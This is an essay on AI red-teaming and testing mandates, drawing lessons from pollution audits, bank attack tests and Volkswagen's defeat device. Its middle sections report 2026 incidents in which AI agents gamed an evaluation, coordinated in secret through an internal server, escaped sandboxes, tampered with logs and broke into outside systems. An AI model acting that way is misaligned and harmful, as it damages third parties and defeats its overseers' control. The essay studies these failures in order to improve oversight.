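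A contest such as the later one that Gray Swan ran with CAISI can rank models fairly well, because everyone attacks them under the same rules. Contests are less reliable for measuring progress over time, because the attackers improve too. Organisers could correct for this by including an old model in every new contest. Suppose attacks on the old model succeeded 20% of the time in the first contest and 30% in the second. A new model with a 20% rate in the second contest would be safer than the old one, even though the old model had the same rate in the first.

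GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in Gray Swan's tests is useful evidence because both models faced identical attacks. But the abilities that safeguards restrict have also become more dangerous. The institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. It also cited estimates that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Strong safeguards on a closed model may therefore only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, and the delay is useful mainly if other people use it to prepare.

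### When test results changed a release

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release is the best-known case of a developer holding back a model because of its hacking ability. In one test, described in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), researchers told the model to try to escape from its sandbox. It succeeded, using an exploit that Anthropic's system card calls "moderately sophisticated", then emailed a researcher and published details of its actions online.

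The restriction showed that a company will sometimes give up sales over a safety concern. But by June, Anthropic was selling two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Restricting a release does not protect against what a model does in the developer's own tests, and Mythos 5 was one of the models that later broke into outside systems.

The outcome for OpenAI's Astra was more typical. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold and began using software to monitor all use of Astra. Both the test results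 and the Hugging Face break-in in July contributed to these decisions.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the rating. OpenAI wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance at each step. It published the system card two days later. Reaching the threshold had triggered stronger safeguards rather than a ban, as intended under the framework, and OpenAI itself decided whether those safeguards were strong enough.

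Developers have also launched models despite testers' warnings, as OpenAI did in 2025 with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Nobody outside the companies knows how often developers heed or overrule such warnings. A developer has little reason to announce that it dropped a model after a bad test, and even less reason to announce that it overruled its testers.

### The break-ins of 2026

The most serious known failures of 2026 arose from testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July break-in to evaluations that included ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to learn what its models could do, and relied on sandboxes to keep them off the internet. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to get the answers without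 solving them.

The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had turned an internal server for software packages into a message board and used the same server to reach the internet. Ninety-three percent of the ExploitGym tasks they discussed there came from the unsolved group. They then broke into Hugging Face in search of solutions, took limited private data and gained control of parts of its infrastructure, but the break-in did not raise their scores. Most already had the secret text that counted as a correct answer, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had obtained it.

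Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises for an outside inquiry, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents were involved, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings. Within four hours, the agents developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs. An evaluation that agents can cheat on this thoroughly is a poor guide to their ability.

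An agent left the first message on the server on 12 May, during training, and another reached the internet on 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the people who led the response to a server failure in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They rebuilt the server, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July, agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that another internal model, from the same family as Astra, later used a signing key left behind by earlier agents to create a new administrator credential.

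Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI began investigating in response to one of its own security alerts. OpenAI later searched the training records and found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had been increasing during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. More red-teaming might have found the server vulnerability earlier, but staff had already seen the most important warning sign, and the people who could have acted on it had not heard about it.

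Anthropic discovered break-ins by its own models only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environments.

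In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. It had considered that it might be on the real internet but persuaded itself that it was not. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, had continued after recognising that its target was real, but Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three cases.

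The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had only a 4% chance of seeing one. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic, Irregular and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had all missed them. A duty to keep records would have made no difference, because Anthropic already had the transcripts and nobody had searched them for such incidents. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has disclosed a similar incident.

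Tests of hacking ability are risky because evaluators often remove the product's safeguards and give the model a realistic target. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the attacks. Abandoning such tests would be worse, since developers would then learn what their models could do only after releasing them. But a law that requires more of these tests should also set security standards for wherever they take place, including the premises and servers of outside evaluators. Europe's Code of Practice asks evaluators for adequate information security, which helps protect a developer's secrets, but evaluators also need to prevent the model from escaping the test environment.

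### OpenAI's September pause

During its August pause, OpenAI attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses and began rebuilding them so that no single failure would give a model access to the internet. On 20 September, an agent in training still reached the internet. It was working on a research question and was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the filter for internet addresses and used it to consult an outside chatbot. Either the August tests missed this gap or it appeared later.

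The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. The rules OpenAI had announced in August required staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert.

*OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and announced the wider halt on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement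 came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents from the summer, including one in which agents had used developer keys to collect government data, all of it public.

According to OpenAI, the pause lasted until 1 October. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that the company blocked the route in two independent layers. OpenAI will not resume training the model that escaped and plans to start a new run instead. In October, Campbell (2026) reported a broader rule in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, under which the company will no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training.

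OpenAI described its new controls in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its strongest models now continually try to break out of the research environment, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. According to 日本時事新聞, the output also stops if the central system fails. This addresses the fault of 20 September directly, though the 35 seconds begin only when a person or program gives the order.

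| Incident | How the developer noticed | Time until it noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Review of old transcripts | Up to about three months |
| OpenAI, July | Security alert | 11 days after agents regained internet access |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Automatic monitoring | 15 minutes |

### Two readings of the record

An optimist can argue that the industry is finding its failures while they still do little harm. OpenAI's detection time fell from days to minutes in two months. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the three organisations were running without the full safeguards of a released product, and the known damage was limited. Both developers published embarrassing accounts in enough detail for others to learn from them, and OpenAI stopped its most valuable work until it had made repairs. It also accepted a heavy computing load for monitoring, which it estimates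 adds about 20% to the computing being monitored. The time needed to get past the best safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to seven hours.

A sceptic would reply that developers learned mostly from accidents. OpenAI tightened its research environments after Hugging Face had already been harmed, and Anthropic searched its records because a competitor's failure had been exposed. The August repairs did not prevent the September escape. Evaluators had tested whether models could hack but paid too little attention to whether their own sandboxes could contain a model that could. The UK institute defeated every safeguard it tested, and the strongest protection covers only a few products and kinds of misuse. Developers also supply much of the evidence about their own repairs.

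The case that testing has made AI systems safer is stronger for misuse, where independent testers measured the improvement and plausibly attributed it to greater effort by developers. Scepticism is more warranted about the conduct of autonomous agents, because the tests before July had not prepared either company for what happened. The faster alert in September is encouraging, but it is one case, and the shutdown that should have followed it failed.

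### How much credit mandates deserve

Little of this progress can confidently be credited to mandates. The UK institute's comparison covers systems released in 2024 and 2025, but Europe's testing duty began only in August 2025 and California's law took effect in January 2026. The institute also depends on voluntary access. Stanciuc (2026) emphasises in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the American government's tests of hacking ability are voluntary too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's own pilot scheme, in which four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models and monitoring from inside the company.

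OpenAI (2026) states in its Frontier Governance Framework that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. The company has an interest in saying so, and it may have adopted some of those practices because it expected a law. But the claim is plausible for the work that mattered most in 2026, because the break-ins involved models being tested, and lawyers dispute whether the EU's Act applies to such testing.

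Simply comparing developers covered by a mandate with those that are not would be misleading, because the thresholds limit coverage to companies with the largest models and, in California, the largest revenues. These companies can afford better red teams and have more customers to lose, so their products might be safer even without a law. They also build the most capable models, so they might have more serious incidents even if the law worked well.

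None of the figures on safeguards or incidents compares developers before and after a mandate took effect with others that it did not cover. A study of that kind could have one independent team measure how many hours an expert needs to defeat each developer's safeguards, before a rule takes effect and again a year later. The change among developers outside the rule would indicate how much improvement to expect anyway. Invented figures show how such a study could go wrong:

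| | Before | A year later | Gain in hours | Gain as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers under the rule | 4 hours | 12 hours | 8 | 3 times |
| Developers outside it | 1 hour | 4 hours | 3 | 4 times |

The rule seems to have added five hours, but the developers outside it improved by a larger multiple of their starting level. Researchers would have to choose between these measures before seeing the results, and the multiple seems fairer when the groups start from such different levels. They would also have to assume that both groups would have improved at the same pace without the rule, which is doubtful if one group consists mainly of wealthy companies with closed models and the other of small developers that release their weights.

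Choosing which risks to test by lottery would avoid most of these problems. The Commission can already run its own evaluations but probably can't test every model for every risk. It could take ten models and eight kinds of risk, then randomly choose four risks to test for each model. Developers would receive the findings and have six months to respond. Testers who did not know which risks had been chosen would then attack all 80 combinations of model and risk. If the safeguards took a median of 10 hours to defeat where the Commission had tested and six where it had not, the required tests would probably explain the difference, because the comparison would include both tested and untested risks for every developer.

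The lottery would still miss part of a mandate's effect. A company that doesn't know which risks will be drawn may prepare for all eight, and a repair for one risk may also protect against another. Both would strengthen safeguards in the untested areas and make the Commission's tests look less useful than they were.

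## What older testing mandates achieved

Researchers have run an experiment on an older testing mandate, the pollution audits that the Indian state of Gujarat requires of its dirtier factories. Banks and carmakers have also faced compulsory tests for years. These mandates provide evidence on questions that the short history of AI testing can't yet settle, such as whether it matters who pays the tester.

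### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution board. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the certificate. But the plant still chose the auditor, as AI developers do under current audit laws and proposed bills.

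These safeguards failed. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit would cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample. Auditors and plants told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At such prices, many auditors evidently skipped some measurements and made up the readings.

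Working with the pollution board, the researchers took all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
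- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems. The table, calculated from the paper's estimates, combines all the pollutants.

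| Out of every 100 readings | Over the limit, according to the engineers | Over the limit, according to the auditors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 44.3 | 15.5 | 28.8 |
| New rules | 38.5 | 33.1 | 5.4 |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors most often reported readings just inside the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the maximum, while the engineers found that 59% did.

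Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. So the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors. This is the best available evidence that testers who depend on the company they test will skew their findings in its favor, and that a different arrangement can largely prevent this.

### From honest reports to cleaner factories

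About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, a 28% cut according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The likely explanation is the way the board punished offenders. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was below one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report and little reason to change anything. More truthful testing reduced harm where the board was prepared to act on it. For AI, this suggests that an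 independent red team will achieve little if the regulator responds to its findings with only a letter.

The size of the reduction is uncertain. A few very dirty plants account for part of it, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine. The effect on air pollution alone was small and statistically insignificant. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

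The experiment also cannot show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Paying auditors more would probably have done little by itself, because without checks on their work they could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant.

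Copying the scheme for AI would be hard. Auditors can measure pollution with an instrument and compare the result with a legal limit, and a second team can repeat the measurement a few days later. If two red teams disagree about a model, the one that found a flaw may have been more skilful or luckier. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the first year, so the researchers could assign them almost interchangeably. Very few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, and an evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in complex fields could last longer than a year.

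A regulator could still check the testers without knowing every flaw in a model. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), which proposes secretly changing what an inspector is supposed to observe to see whether the inspector reports the change. An AI regulator could do the same by giving evaluators a model with a planted flaw. An evaluator that missed the flaw would need more skill or time, and one that found it but left it out of the report should lose its licence.

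### What Gujarat kept, and what it dropped

The court's approval was slow, and the pollution board did not adopt the reform until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that four years later the board had still not introduced the repeat measurements. Officials reviewed the audit reports themselves instead of having independent engineers return to the plants, and gave no reason for the omission. 3ie, which had funded the study, suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain it.

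The board left out the repeat checks on part of the auditors' work, which would have shown whether the rest of the package was working. The experiment tested only the full package, so its 80% figure doesn't apply to the reduced version. Legislators who cite Gujarat in favour of assigning AI auditors should therefore also budget for repeat checks.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since written random assignment into national rules for environmental audits. It left the fees to later guidelines, and other clauses still mention audits that a project's owner assigns. Even a successful experiment took over a decade to reach national law, while leading AI models come out only a few months apart.

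Gujarat's regulator had also paid little attention to the auditors. Manufacturers had sued to abolish the scheme, complaining that the regulator never used the reports, according to a teaching case from the Harvard Kennedy School (2016). In 2010 the court kept the scheme and ordered the regulator to make sure that the data did "not collect dust in the archives". The manufacturers had a self-interested reason to complain, but they were right that reports cost money and bring no benefit if nobody uses them.

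### More tests or better-aimed tests

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a parallel experiment in Gujarat that tested whether a government can improve an unsatisfactory testing regime by inspecting more often. The researchers doubled the board's rate of inspection for a randomly chosen group of plants, and compliance rose only slightly.

The activity figures looked much better than the results. An earlier version of Duflo and colleagues' *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* reported that the plants in this group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. An agency that judged the programme by the number of inspections would have called it a success.

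The researchers think the extra visits were poorly targeted. When inspectors chose where to go, they visited half the plants less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. The researchers' model of the board's behaviour implies that inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the board had poor information about individual plants.

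This finding limits the usefulness of a testing lottery for AI. Random selection is the best way to measure what the tests achieve, but it wastes many of them on models that are probably safe. A regulator could assign most of its testers to the models and risks that worry it most, and the rest to models and risks chosen at random. It would then catch more problems and still learn whether its suspicions were right. A mandate that requires the same number of attacks on every model doesn't let the regulator concentrate its testing in this way.

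### Attack tests of banks

Banking supervisors have required something much closer to AI red-teaming for over a decade. In Britain's scheme, CBEST, specialists try to break into a bank's live computer systems as a real criminal group or hostile state might. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulators choose which firms to test. The firm then hires one accredited company to study who might attack it and write the scenarios, and another to carry them out. Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test, because staff who expected an attack would be unusually alert.

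The European Central Bank created a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made such tests compulsory for selected financial firms. DORA's Article 26, reproduced in the European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a test at least every three years unless the authority changes the interval. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules.

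| | CBEST | DORA, modelled on TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the scenarios | An accredited outside company | An outside company, with comments from the authority's test managers |
| Who attacks | An accredited outside company | Outsiders at least every third time; the firm's own testers may do the others |
| Who approves the testers | An accreditation body; the firm makes the choice | The authority, after the firm has chosen |
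| Who sees the results | The firm and its regulator, normally without redactions | The firm, the testing authority and the firm's supervisors |
| What happens to the flaws | The firm writes a repair plan and the regulator supervises it | The firm writes a repair plan, which supervisors discuss with the test managers |

Both schemes specify far more than Europe's AI Act, which calls only for "adversarial testing", and they do so without having to prescribe individual attacks. Under DORA, the attack phase should last at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the bank's control group can, with the authority's agreement, give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. The test can then still reveal weaknesses in the inner defences when the outer one holds. OpenAI did something similar for Britain's AI Security Institute when it switched off individual safeguards.

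DORA also requires a bank to carry out the test when it can't find qualified testers, whereas the EU's code for AI developers lets a developer that searches and finds no qualified evaluator go without outside testing. The bank may hire people who meet only some of the criteria, provided that it reduces the added risk and the authority reviews their qualifications.

The EU encourages its authorities to keep officials who manage a bank's test from supervising that bank during the test. This separation only partly answers the old worry that people who mistake red-teaming for an audit will hide their weaknesses, because supervisors see the summary and the repair plan afterwards.

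### The same weaknesses every year

CBEST reports show that testing under a well-designed mandate can keep finding serious flaws without making them rare. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) listed missing multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), poorly separated networks and gaps in monitoring, and called network weaknesses a "recurring issue". The *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) found firms that kept passwords in plain text and let administrators log in without a second check. The *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) found staff storing passwords in spreadsheets and some helpdesks doing little or nothing to verify callers. Testers in that year's 13 assessments used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per firm.

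The reports don't establish that the banks treat the exercise as a formality. Each report covers only the firms that took part in the latest round, so it can't show whether the previous year's firms fixed their weaknesses. The reports also don't give the share of firms with each weakness, so a weakness could become less common and still appear in the list of common findings. According to the 2023 report, some firms expelled attackers before they reached important services.

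The reports are better evidence that lessons spread slowly from tested firms to others. The Bank of England publishes its findings for the whole sector to use, yet newly tested firms keep making well-known mistakes. In its 2025 report, the Bank warns that quick repairs often leave the underlying cause in place, such as a firm's failure to keep track of its equipment. It also urges firms to change testing companies between assessments, and regulators will ask for an explanation if they don't.

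CBEST comes close to meeting most of the conditions for real scrutiny. The tests imitate capable attackers, and unredacted results go to a competent authority, which follows up on repairs. It is unknown whether CBEST reduces harm, because the annual reports do not compare real break-ins at tested and untested firms. That comparison would be difficult anyway, since regulators select the most important firms for testing, and these are also the most attractive targets.

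Banks have advantages in testing that AI developers lack. Success is easier to recognise, accredited companies have done the testing for years, and the most common faults have known remedies, such as a second login check. If familiar, repairable faults persist after ten years of testing, lawmakers shouldn't expect an AI mandate to eliminate unfamiliar ones quickly.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

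Banks keep their attack tests secret from most of their staff, but carmakers knew exactly how regulators would test exhaust emissions. The car ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen used this knowledge to cheat. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, software in about 482,000 American diesel cars detected the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. It switched the emission controls fully on in the laboratory and reduced their effectiveness on the road, where the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

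The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, exposed the problem without looking for fraud. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the test method did not explain the other two cars' high readings.

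Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the repaired cars and found emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models. Outsiders had found the discrepancy, but the company confessed because an agency kept investigating and could stop sales.

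Years of official emissions tests failed to find the failure that mattered because the cars could detect when they were being tested. Running the same laboratory test more often would only have produced more passes. Europe has since added emissions tests on public roads. For AI models that recognise tests, the closest equivalent is to compare their behaviour in tests with their behaviour in real use.

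AI evaluators would find that comparison harder to make. The West Virginia engineers could obtain ordinary cars, fit instruments to the exhaust and drive them without Volkswagen's permission. Real conversations with a chatbot are private and mostly held by the developer, and outsiders can't access a model that the company uses only internally. The engineers also had a legal limit to compare their readings with, and no such limit exists for deception by an AI agent.

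### Bank stress tests and published results

Bank stress tests offer some evidence on what happens when a government publishes test results. Supervisors imagine a severe recession and calculate whether each bank would still have enough capital to absorb its losses. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, American regulators published results for 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, found that investors had mostly worked out beforehand which banks were short of capital, but not by how much, and that share prices moved in response to this new information. The detailed figures were therefore more useful than a list of passes and failures, which is an argument against the one-sentence summaries that California's AI law may allow.

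Publication helped in 2009 partly because the US government had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately. Europe's experience was much worse. Its supervisors tested 91 banks in 2010 and failed only seven. The main Irish banks passed, and within months Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July 2011 and needed a bailout that October. Publishing the results of undemanding tests gave investors false comfort, and a clean result from an undemanding red-team exercise could do the same to an AI developer's customers.

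The American test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies, shows how a fixed test becomes outdated. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator assumed too mild a fall in house prices and never updated its model of mortgage losses while the rule was in force. The test badly underestimated the losses, and the government had to take over both companies in September 2008.

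Tests can also become predictable even when supervisors update them. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that the losses projected for the same banks in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated. The banks' businesses may have changed little in a year, so this doesn't prove that they were gaming the test. But a bank that can forecast its result can adjust its portfolio to the test instead of to the risks it faces.

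The Federal Reserve long kept important details of its models confidential, partly for that reason. Banks complained that they couldn't challenge a secret calculation that set their capital requirements. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comments on them. The White House faces a similar complaint about its classified benchmark for AI. Supervisors can reduce the conflict by explaining the method and changing the scenario every year.
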